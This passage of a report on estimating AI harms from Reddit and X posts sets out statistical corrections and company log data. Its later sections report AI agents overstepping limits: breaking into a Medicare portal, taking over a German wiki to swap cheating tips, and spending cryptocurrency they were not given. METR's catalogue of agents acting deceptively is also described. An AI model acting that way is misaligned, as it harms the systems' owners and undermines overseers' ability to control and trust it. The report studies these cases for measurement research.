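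Without the text of deleted posts, nobody can check how a language model sorted them. If the model put a fifth of them in the wrong category, the error would be permanent. A team can reduce this risk by having people label a random sample of posts during the first days, before most deletions, and publishing the model's error rate for each category. For posts about suicide or abuse, a team may still decide not to save the text.

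## When can weighting and statistical models correct the counts?

A researcher who knows how many posts of each kind have disappeared can work back from the remaining posts to the original number. Some statistical methods can also estimate the number of incidents that appear on no list. Each method relies on an assumption about the missing cases, and a wrong assumption usually causes more error than a small sample does.

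### Weighting the posts that survive

Inverse probability weighting counts each surviving post as 1 divided by its estimated chance of surviving. If $\pi_i$ is that chance for post $i$, the estimated number of posts that people originally wrote is

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

where the sum covers only the survivors.

Suppose people write 1,000 posts about mental health crises involving a chatbot and 1,000 complaints about faulty code, and 600 of the crisis posts and 950 of the complaints survive. Crisis posts then make up 39% of the remaining posts instead of half. If the researcher knows that the survival rates are 60% and 95%, they can count each remaining crisis post as 1.67 posts and each remaining complaint as 1.05, which restores both totals to about 1,000.

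Now suppose a filter had removed 200 of the crisis posts before the researcher first saved anything. The researcher saves the remaining 800, finds 600 of them a week later, and calculates a survival rate of 600/800, or 75%. The corrected total is 600/0.75 = 800, so crisis posts appear to be 44% of all posts. The weighting has corrected about half of the error, and the researcher could detect the rest only with moderators' logs.

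Weighting also gives wrong results when some posts in a group are more likely to survive than others. If moderators remove posts about suicide more often than other crisis posts, the corrected total is right but the share about suicide is too low, so the researcher needs a separate survival rate for those posts. Researchers often estimate each post's chance of surviving from several features, such as the forum, the account's age and the wording. When survival also depends on something they did not record, weighting can be unstable as well as biased. *Instability of inverse probability weighting methods* (2025) examines this problem.

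Very low survival rates cause trouble even when the researcher knows them exactly. If people write 100 posts from throwaway accounts and 2% survive, each survivor stands for 50 posts. Two will remain on average, but about 13% of the time none will, and the estimate will be zero. With four survivors it will be 200. A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted posts that would give the same precision:

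$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of post $i$. If 980 posts have a weight of 1 and 20 have a weight of 50, the 1,000 posts are only as informative as 77. *proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking estimates that rest on imperfect measurements, uses this check because weights can vary a lot when the sample differs greatly from the population. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

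The same division corrects for the errors of a program that sorts posts. A researcher multiplies the number of flagged posts by the precision, to remove the false ones, and divides by the recall, to add the missed ones. For the Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues, a precision of 0.70 and a recall of about 0.80 turn 575,000 flagged posts into roughly 500,000 real ones, because the two errors partly cancel. But the test sample was small, so the recall could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.99 and the corrected total anywhere from about 406,000 to 958,000.

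Weights can also turn a sample of posts into a sample of people. An account that posts 50 times a day is about 50 times as likely to appear in a random sample of posts as one that posts once a day. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on X, drew 10,000 accounts from 4.3 million, with each account's chance of selection inversely proportional to its average posting rate. This produced roughly a random sample of active English-speaking accounts. A study of AI harms could use the same method to estimate how many people complain, rather than how many complaints there are. It would still miss people who read X but never post.

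### Matching a platform's users to the population

Post-stratification corrects for a platform having, say, too many young men. The researcher sorts people into groups, measures each group separately, and combines the results using the groups' shares of the population:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_g P_g\,\bar{y}_g$$

Here $P_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $\bar{y}_g$ is the group's sample average. Suppose a researcher reads the Reddit histories of 1,000 chatbot users, 800 of them under 40. Bad medical advice comes up in 2% of the younger users' histories and 6% of the older users', or 2.8% overall. If half of all chatbot users are over 40, the corrected figure is 4%.

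That figure is right only if older Reddit users resemble older chatbot users elsewhere. Even then, it estimates only how many people would have described bad advice, because reweighting by age does not correct for people who never noticed the error or chose not to write about it.

Weighting can correct an estimate of how many users have complaints about AI only if the sample includes users who have none. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used posts on X to poll American voters. It searched for all the presidential candidates in one query because separate searches would have produced too many supporters of small parties. Half of the search effort went to trending topics, to reach people less interested in politics. A search for complaints about AI returns only people who complain. Weighting them by age could improve the estimated mix of complaints, but the share of users who had one would still be unknown.

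Researchers also need to know how the platform's users compare with the population. *How Biased is the Population of Facebook Users?* (2020) compares Facebook's users with the US census and calculates correction factors for several attributes, including gender and education. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) notes that researchers typically don't know how likely a person of a given age and sex is to be on a platform, and estimates this for Twitter. For AI harms, the relevant population is the users of a particular chatbot, and no census describes them.

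Pseudonymous accounts add a further difficulty because researchers have to guess who is behind them. In *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works using more than 850,000 comments and posts from 2016 to 2020 in which users stated their age, gender or political party, for example by writing "F27" next to "I". They trained models to predict these traits from the subreddits in which each user took part. Given one man and one woman at random, the best model would rank them correctly a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With plenty of data, its estimates of a group's share of users were off by just under 15 percentage points on average.

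An error of that size can make the weights badly wrong. Suppose women are half of a chatbot's users and the model estimates that they wrote 35% of the reports in a sample. If the true share is 20%, each woman should count as 2.5 people, and if it is 50%, she should count as one. Throwaway accounts are harder still, because someone who has posted in only one subreddit gives the model almost no information.

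Post-stratification has had mixed results where researchers could check it. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019) used the language of 6.06 million Twitter users to predict heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and self-reported health in 2,041 US counties. Without correction, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.640 with the official figures. Six standard ways of weighting users by combinations of age, gender, income and education all made the predictions worse, with correlations between 0.473 and 0.627.

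The standard methods failed mostly for two reasons. The software estimates of users' ages and incomes were too close to the average, and some counties had as few as 100 users, so a handful of people in a rare group received very large weights. Giorgi and colleagues adjusted the estimates to match the known spread of ages and incomes among Twitter users and merged groups that were too small. Weighting by income then raised the average correlation to 0.674. But the researchers needed official health figures to discover that the standard methods had failed and to choose the settings that worked, and nobody has such figures for AI harms.

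Cerina used a language model to guess the demographics and votes of about 1,050 X users from their profiles and posts, then used a statistical model to adjust the results to the electorate. The poll predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 states, counting the District of Columbia, but its typical error in the winning margin was 7.3 points, and only 61% of the election results fell inside intervals that should have contained 90% of them. It missed most of the shift towards the Republicans among Hispanic voters, underestimating it by 17.8 points. Cerina suspects that the language model classified some conservative Hispanic users as white because they did not fit its stereotype.

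The same could happen with AI harms. If a model classifies everyone who complains about a deleted database as a young man, the weights will reduce the influence of older women who made such complaints instead of increasing it.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between incomplete lists. If one list has $n_1$ incidents, another has $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both, the estimated total is

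$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a search of X finds 300 incidents and a search of news reports finds 200, with 20 in common. The X search found 20 of the 200 incidents in the news, or 10%. If it also found 10% of all incidents, there were 3,000 in total. The two lists contain 480 different incidents, or 16% of that total, and dividing 480 by 0.16 gives 3,000 again. Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021) use this second calculation in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*. It resembles inverse probability weighting, except that the probability of an incident being on at least one list is estimated from the overlap between the lists.

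With only 20 incidents in common, chance alone makes the 95% confidence interval wide, from about 1,800 to 4,000. Violating the method's assumptions can cause larger errors.

The formula requires that appearing on one list does not change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. Journalists often find cases on X, so publicity there makes an incident more likely to appear on both lists. If publicity doubled the overlap from 10 to 20 without changing the lengths of the lists, the right answer is 300 × 200 / 10 = 6,000, twice the estimate. Official registers have the same problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, on workplace deaths in Norway, explains that a doctor probably learns that a death was work-related when the police and the labour inspectorate have been notified, and so also records it as work-related. *Performance of French medico-administrative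 databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* found that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also report it to other registers. It strongly recommends using at least three sources, because researchers need a third list to assess the dependence between two, but only one of the studies it reviewed used three.

The estimate can instead be too high when each list could include incidents that the other could not. Suppose 1,000 incidents could reach either list, 500 could only appear on X, and 1,000 could only appear in the news. If the X search finds 20% of the incidents it could find and the news search finds 10%, the lists again have 300 and 200 incidents with 20 in common. The formula again gives 3,000, but the true total is 2,500. If only the X list had incidents that the other could not include, and the X search found them at the same rate as the shared ones, the estimate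 would be correct.

Estimating each kind of incident separately can remove some of this error. Das and colleagues imagine two regions with equal populations. People in region A have a 90% chance of being on one list and a 10% chance of being on the other, and in region B the chances are reversed. With 1,000 people in each region, both lists have 1,000 names and share 180, so the formula gives about 5,600 people instead of 2,000. Applied to each region separately, it correctly gives 900 × 100 / 90 = 1,000 people. For AI harms, the groups could be deaths that lead to lawsuits and file deletions by coding agents. This works only if the researcher has recorded whatever makes the lists differ, and if some incidents of every kind appear on both.

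Researchers must also recognise when the same incident appears on both lists. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age* (2025) compared two records of deaths in Freetown, Sierra Leone, where names had varied spellings and reported ages were unreliable. The researchers expected to miss matches, so they added an estimate that arbitrarily assumed they had found only half of them. In the example above, if the 20 matches were only half of the real ones, the total would fall from 3,000 to 1,500. An anonymous post and a news report that names neither the user nor the date can be just as hard to match.

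The method fails completely when one list feeds another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a merged dataset of aviation accidents, abandoned a plan to estimate how many accidents were missing by comparison with two global compilations, because it already included both. The overlap would have come from the merging itself, and modelling the dependence cannot correct for that.

Some collections of AI incidents are linked in the same way, such as MIT's tracker and the AI Incident Database. Separate teams searching X and Reddit for the same kind of incident would produce more independent lists. Viral cases would still increase the overlap because both teams would find them, while people who use only one of the platforms would reduce it. These errors would push the estimate in opposite directions, so the researchers could not treat it even as a minimum.

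### Why millions of posts can be worth 400 people

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of any sample average is the product of three terms:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the sample's average minus the population's. On the right, $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much people differ. The data defect correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample, across the whole population. The equation is exact whenever the recorded answers are accurate.

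Random sampling keeps $\rho$ extremely close to zero, but people who choose for themselves whether to post do not. For self-selected data, the number of random respondents that would give an equally accurate answer is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

If 1% of people post and the correlation is 0.005, their posts give about as much information as 404 random respondents. Meng estimated a correlation of about that size from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. Self-reports from 1% of American eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would therefore have given about as much information as 400 random respondents.

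Even a correlation of 0.005 between receiving a harmful answer and posting can bias an estimate. Suppose half of a chatbot's users have received a harmful answer, and 1.05% of them post compared with 0.95% of other users. The correlation is then 0.005, and 52.5% of the people who post will have received a harmful answer, compared with 50% of all users. The usual margin of error for a sample of 2.3 million people would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the researcher would be almost certain of a wrong figure. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

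The distortion is worse for rare harms. If one user in 1,000 has been harmed, the same correlation means that about 2.6% of harmed users post, compared with 1% of the others. Harmed people then make up 0.26% of those who post, more than two and a half times the true rate. A random sample of 400 would be no better, because it would contain less than one harmed person on average.

The paradox appeared in large surveys of Covid-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two of them with official records. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A Census Bureau survey, with about 75,000 responses a week, overestimated it by 14 points.

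*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply, objects that the correlation does not account for errors other than sampling bias and does not help judge whether a survey can track trends. Counts of AI harms can likewise be far too high every month and still show the right trend, as long as harmed people's willingness to post stays the same.

Researchers can't calculate $\rho$ from the posts alone, because everyone in the data has posted. Meng calculated it after the election from the official result. For AI harms, the equation is useful mainly for testing how much a conclusion depends on who posts. If 0.26% of the people in a sample report a harm, the true rate is about 0.13% if harmed people are twice as likely to post as others, 0.05% if they are five times as likely, and 0.03% if they are ten times as likely. A researcher who can't rule out any of these ratios should publish the whole range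 of rates.

### When removal depends on what the post said

A selection model tries to estimate how removal depends on content that the researcher cannot see. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. It combines an equation for whether a post survives with one for an outcome, such as how severe the described harm is on a ten-point scale. In its simplest form, the average severity of the surviving posts is

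$$E[y \mid \text{survived}] = \mu + c\,\lambda(\pi)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average severity of all posts people wrote, $\pi$ is the share that survived, and $c$ is negative if severe posts are more likely to disappear. The function $\lambda$ comes from the normal distribution and is about 0.64 when 60% of posts survive, 0.20 when 90% survive, and zero when all survive.

Suppose a forum's moderators are sometimes short-staffed for reasons unrelated to what people write. In ordinary weeks, 60% of harm posts survive, and those posts have an average severity of 4.0. In short-staffed weeks, 90% survive, and their average is 4.45. Each kind of week gives one equation, and solving the two together gives $c \approx -1$ and $\mu \approx 4.65$. In effect, the model estimates how average severity changes as removals become rarer, then extrapolates to a forum with no removals.

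The correction works only if moderator staffing affects which posts are removed but is otherwise unrelated to how severe posts are. If moderation teams are short-staffed during school holidays, when more teenagers post, the rise in severity may come from the teenagers rather than from fewer removals, and the estimate will be wrong. A researcher who has no outside influence on removals, such as staffing, can still run the model, but the correction then depends on the assumption that severity follows a bell curve, which the surviving posts alone can't confirm.

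Worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski did much to develop, replace assumptions with a range. If a share $s$ of posts survives and a share $p$ of the survivors has some feature, the share among all posts lies between

$$s\,p \quad \text{and} \quad s\,p + (1-s)$$

The lower limit is the share if none of the missing posts has the feature, and the upper limit is the share if all of them do. If people write 1,000 posts about AI harms and 800 remain, 80 of them about self-harm, the true share about self-harm is between 8% and 28%. The range is always as wide as the share of posts that are missing, however many posts the researcher collects.

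A little more information can narrow the range. If the forum's rules make moderators at least as likely to remove posts about self-harm as other posts, the lower limit rises to 10%. If someone checks the moderators' log and finds that at most half of the removed posts were about self-harm, the upper limit falls to 18%. Together, these give a range of 10% to 18%, which is precise enough for many decisions.

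Bounds are much less helpful for harms that people never posted about. In the report's opening example, only 1.5% of harms were counted, so the bounds on the share of any one kind of harm would range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### Measuring the effect of a rule change

Some distortions begin on a known date, such as the day a forum bans screenshots or switches from AutoModerator to Rules Hub. An interrupted time series can measure the effect of the change by comparing the remaining posts from before and after that date, so the researcher needs no record of the removed ones.

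Suppose a forum gets 50 harm posts a day until it bans screenshots, and 30 a day afterwards. If similar forums without the ban fell from 100 posts a day to 90 over the same period, about 45 a day would have been normal for this forum. The ban then removed a third of the posts, so later counts should be divided by 0.67. If the forum received 60 harm posts a day a year later, the corrected figure would be 90. Dividing by 0.6, the ratio of 30 to 50, would give 100 because it would also reverse the decline seen on the other forums.

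*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) used comparison forums to study Reddit's quarantine of r/TheRedPill, a forum known for misogyny. Posting fell far more there than in the comparison forums, so a general decline on Reddit could not explain the drop. The use of misogynistic language did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that discussion of the quarantine caused a slight increase in one of their measures. A ban on screenshots could similarly prompt a week of posts complaining about the ban, so it is safer to leave out the days just after the change.

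An interrupted time series on a single forum can't show where its users went. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) describes how, after Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate in 2015, its users moved to Voat and also founded new forums on Reddit, which were quickly banned too. A panel of users would show part of this movement.

The timing of a rule can also mislead researchers about its effect. Moderators often restrict a subject because posts about it have surged, and a surge tends to fade whether or not they act. If complaints jump from 50 a day to 120 after a faulty update and moderators then introduce a filter, complaints may fall back to 50 only because the company fixed the fault. Comparison forums help only if their users had the same faulty product. Researchers can learn more from a change that Reddit makes everywhere at once for reasons unrelated to the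 surge, though this leaves no unaffected forums on Reddit for comparison.

### Several corrections at once

Correcting a count of AI harms may require estimates of the probabilities of noticing, posting, survival, coverage and detection. Suppose a researcher knows each one to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the corrected total is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. If they all run in the same direction, it can be wrong by a factor of 7.6. Correcting only for survival makes the estimate look more precise but leaves the other four errors in place.

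Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to include such uncertainty in a conclusion. They estimate total harm and exposure (the opportunities for harm) in each of two periods. For each of these four estimates they choose a factor $u$, so that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by $u$ and the estimate multiplied by $u$. They then draw many possible sets of values by computer and calculate the share in which harm per exposure rose or fell.

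This method can show how uncertain a comparison between two periods is. If the researcher knows each period's harm to within a factor of 3 and each period's exposure to within a factor of 1.5, the change in harm per exposure is uncertain by a factor of about 5. The risk would have to rise more than fivefold before the data could show it clearly. The method draws the four figures independently, but the same forums and search terms may produce similar errors in both periods. Mengesha and colleagues make this point when they argue that trends are more reliable than totals. Such errors would partly cancel in the comparison, so the calculated range may be too wide.

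The framework also uses incident databases to set a minimum, because the true number of cases cannot be lower than the number correctly recorded. The worked case concerns how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. A language model found 2 cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and at least 10,014 for 2025. Only six of the twelve matching entries for 2025 were about individuals. Three described safety tests, and three were composite entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The composite entries probably account for nearly all of the increase, so it reflects new disclosures more than new harm.

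Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts can't agree or when their plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. They count the lack of an estimate as a finding. Under this rule, many questions about how common an AI harm is would currently get no estimate if social media posts were the only evidence.

### Matching the method to the bias

| Bias | Method | Data required | What remains uncorrected |
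|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators remove some kinds of post more often | Inverse probability weighting | Survival rates for each kind, from early copies or moderators' logs | Posts that vanished before the first copy, and differences within each kind |
| Removal depends on content the researcher can't see | Selection model | An influence on removal that does not affect what people write | Errors if that influence also changes the posts, or the model has the wrong shape |
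| The same, with no such influence available | Worst-case bounds | The share of posts that are missing | The answer remains a range, often a wide one |
| A sorting program makes mistakes | Multiplying by precision and dividing by recall | A large random sample of flagged and unflagged posts that people have labelled | Posts outside the collection |
| Busy accounts supply most of the posts | Weighting by the inverse of posting rate | Each account's age and number of posts | People who never post |
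| A platform's users differ from the population | Post-stratification | Users' age, sex and so on, the population's make-up, and a sample that includes unharmed users | Differences between people on and off the platform within each group |
| Every list of incidents is incomplete | Capture-recapture | Two or preferably three independent lists, with incidents that researchers can match | Incidents that no list could contain, and hidden links between the lists |
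| Harmed people post more readily than others | Sensitivity test with Meng's equation | A plausible range for the difference, or an outside benchmark | The true value within that range |
| A rule or filter changes on a known date | Interrupted time series with comparison forums | Regular counts before and after the change | Gradual changes, and other events on the same date |
| Users move between forums | Panels of users | Posting histories across the platform | Throwaway accounts and people who leave the platform |
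| Popular posts are easier to find | Random sampling | Access to all posts, or to a random selection | Publicity that prompts new posts |
| People don't notice a harm, or never post about it | None of these without outside evidence | Measurements of harm made outside social media | The whole gap |

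## What do surveys, company records and drug safety monitoring add?

Weighting can't recover a harm that nobody noticed or wrote about, so researchers need evidence from outside social media. AI companies hold a lot of it because they can search their users' conversations whether or not anyone complains.

### What companies find in their logs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion.

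| Company | What it measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users in a week |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of users in a week |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of users in a week |
| Anthropic | Claude confirms a delusion or makes things up (severe potential to distort beliefs) | 0.076% of conversations |
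| Anthropic | Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations |
| Anthropic | A severely vulnerable user, for instance in acute crisis | About 0.3% of conversations |

The two figures near 0.07% are similar only by coincidence. OpenAI's is a share of users and describes their condition, which may have predated their use of ChatGPT, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations and describes what the chatbot did.

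OpenAI's chief executive said at the time that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, as the internet ethicist Raicu notes. With that many users, OpenAI's rates correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Rowe and colleagues found 5,393 Reddit posts about severe mental health crises and self-harm across all AI products in 18 months, or about 70 a week.

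Dividing one number by the other does not give the share of harmed people who post, because most of the 1.2 million may have received good answers or answers that made no difference. Counting harms would require knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly to them, and OpenAI published only the change in that rate. It estimated that a model update had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. If the rate for suicidal users fell by 65% from 10%, about 42,000 people a week would still get a bad response, compared with about 4,200 if it fell from 1%. OpenAI also gave the new model scores of 91% to 97%, but those come from deliberately difficult test conversations and don't show how often it responds badly in ordinary use.

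The mix of problems also differs from the one on Reddit. In OpenAI's estimates, at least as many users show signs of a crisis as show heightened attachment. In the Reddit data, posts mourning a lost AI companion outnumber posts about severe crises by more than 50%. One would expect this difference if people write more readily about grief than about suicide and moderators remove more posts about suicide. The categories match poorly, though, since a user can be attached to a chatbot without losing it.

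### How good are the companies' numbers?

Rare conditions are hard to measure even with complete logs. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.02% of users actually show signs of psychosis, and the detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 other users. The measured rate would be 0.07%, three and a half times the true rate. OpenAI did not publish the detector's error rates with its estimates. It also warned that later measurements may not be comparable, so a future rise or fall in these rates would not by itself establish a trend.

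Sharma and colleagues first used a model to discard conversations with little relevance, and it kept almost 90% of those with any moderate or severe problem. A stronger model then rated the rest, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. That test is lenient because it counts the two as agreeing when the human rated a conversation "moderate" and the model rated it "severe". The figure of 0.076% for severe cases could therefore be far from the true rate, although the figure for moderate and severe cases together, a much larger group, is more reliable.

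Companies also choose the unit they report in. OpenAI found signs of psychosis in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. These figures describe the same finding, but the second sounds seven times smaller. Neither gives the share of users affected in a year, which would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week and about 3.6% if they were different people each week.

Companies have an interest in reporting low figures, and OpenAI released its estimates in an announcement about how much ChatGPT had improved. Outsiders can't check the estimates without the logs. Results that embarrass the company publishing them deserve more trust. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

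People who liked such a conversation have no reason to complain about it on Reddit. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual distortion a probable minimum, because a user who later regrets following Claude's advice rarely returns to the conversation to say so.

Logs can also contain false trends. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe problems became more common, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models. But users choose whether to rate a conversation, just as they choose whether to post on Reddit, and the researchers accept that a change in who gives feedback could explain the rise. The random sample from December 2025 avoids this problem, but it covers only one week. Repeating it every few months would produce a trend that does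 not depend on who gives feedback.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find failures that nobody had thought to look for. OpenAI used models to detect mistakes from the way users respond, such as a worsening tone. This method finds annoyed users who would never post about the mistake, but like Reddit, it misses people who were harmed but are satisfied.

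### Harms that never enter the logs

A company's logs record what happens inside its own product. If a criminal clones a pensioner's voice with one company's software and writes the script with another's, neither company's logs will show that the pensioner's daughter paid a ransom. The delivery drivers who complain on Reddit about unfair software may never have used a chatbot, so chatbot logs may miss their complaints. Logs also don't show what a user did after closing the app. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so a dependence that built up over months would be hard to recognise.

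The logs give much stronger evidence about differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Reports on X show the opposite pattern, partly because programmers write most of them and partly because the two sources cover different harms.

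Outsiders can estimate how often a model fails without the company's logs by having it respond to public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this method at OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had newer models write a new final answer to each. Another model judged whether each answer showed any of 19 kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the failure rates with those in at least 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

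The public data predicted the real rates to within a factor of about three on average, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11. These estimates are crude, but they are rates per conversation, which a count of posts cannot provide. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in 3 out of 100,000. The same kind of judge rated both sets, so the agreement does not show that the judgments were correct.

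The method was least accurate for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, which is where the X study most needs other evidence. Errors for these were about 37 times larger. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and has few long tasks with tools. Companies have suitable records. OpenAI's monitoring system reviews tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents its own staff use, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. If a company published the monthly number of agent sessions, even without failure counts, researchers could check whether growth in use accounts for the fivefold rise in incidents on X.

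### Did social media reveal the rogue agents first?

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of which took place in May or June. Three cases are documented well enough to compare the dates.

| Case | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
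| Agents turn a German programming wiki into a message board | From May | Some weeks before September | Outside researchers find it in late August, and Reuters reports it on 4 September |
| An agent breaks into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emails the agency on 10 September, and the prime minister announces it two weeks later |
| A model spends cryptocurrency from a wallet that testers had not given it | 26 June | September | OpenAI publishes it in October |

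None of the accounts of these cases credits a Reddit or X post with the discovery. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters that the researchers found the wiki by searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. The wiki's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June, so somebody outside OpenAI had seen the activity, but it had not become public. Moderation also affected the evidence itself, because the deleted pages held the messages in which agents shared ways to cheat.

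After the Reuters story, volunteers on a Discord server called Swarmchasers searched for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. They traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, though nobody has independently confirmed much of it (Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026)). This online community added to the record by investigating together on Discord, which studies of Reddit and X do not cover.

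These agents went astray during OpenAI's own training and testing, so no ChatGPT user was there to post a screenshot. The victims noticed little either. Australia's government set up an inquiry into why its security agencies had missed the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not have found such cases with any search terms. The company list and the X list cover almost separate sets of events, so capture-recapture can't be used to estimate the total from their overlap either.

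Company disclosures also involve delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from documents released in parliament. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at a public address for security tips, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. ABC News reported the prime minister's date for the breach, 18 July, which is a month later than the date in the documents, so an analyst relying on that report would misdate the case.

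A chart of OpenAI's cases by publication date would show a surge in September and October, when the company had set up a new disclosure framework and was reviewing old records. A chart by date of occurrence would show a peak in May and June followed by a fall. That fall might be real, since OpenAI has cut its models off from the live internet during training, or later cases might not yet have come to light. Epidemiologists face the same problem with the most recent weeks of an outbreak, and usually leave those weeks out or adjust them using past reporting delays.

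### A catalogue that depends on candour

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Each case has one score for how far the agent overstepped and another for how much it deceived. An AI model assigns the scores within tiers that METR defined. The list has included 44 cases, none of them from social media.

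| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that asked to stay anonymous | 2 |

Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public cases because it published detailed accounts of what its models did. Ranking companies by their number of cases would therefore put one of the most open companies at the top. METR also included only the cheating attempts it found most interesting, out of more than 100 in its tests. Atherton, the editor of the AI Incident Database, gives a similar warning about that collection, which contains a cluster of cases from Kosovo because Atherton went looking for them.

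The list is better suited to judging severity. Twenty-five of the cases involve both overstepping and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR often had the transcript, whereas a reader of a post on X usually has one screenshot. A strong test of the X study would be to have METR's graders score a random sample of its 698 incidents on the same scale.

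Outside investigators also have limited independence. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit to investigate. It limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that such groups depend on the companies for access and so have reason to stay on good terms with them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

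### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting duties could make disclosure less dependent on companies' goodwill. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the European Union had such duties for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Nolan gives the time limit as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the German wiki but would not say when. Researchers can't count reports that the authorities don't publish, so the duty has so far added little to the public record.

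Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki, and quotes the head of a watchdog group saying that existing transparency laws would not cover such events. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it defines these mainly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. That definition is far from covering agents that swap cheating tips on a wiki, and it also excludes almost everything people complain about on Reddit and X.

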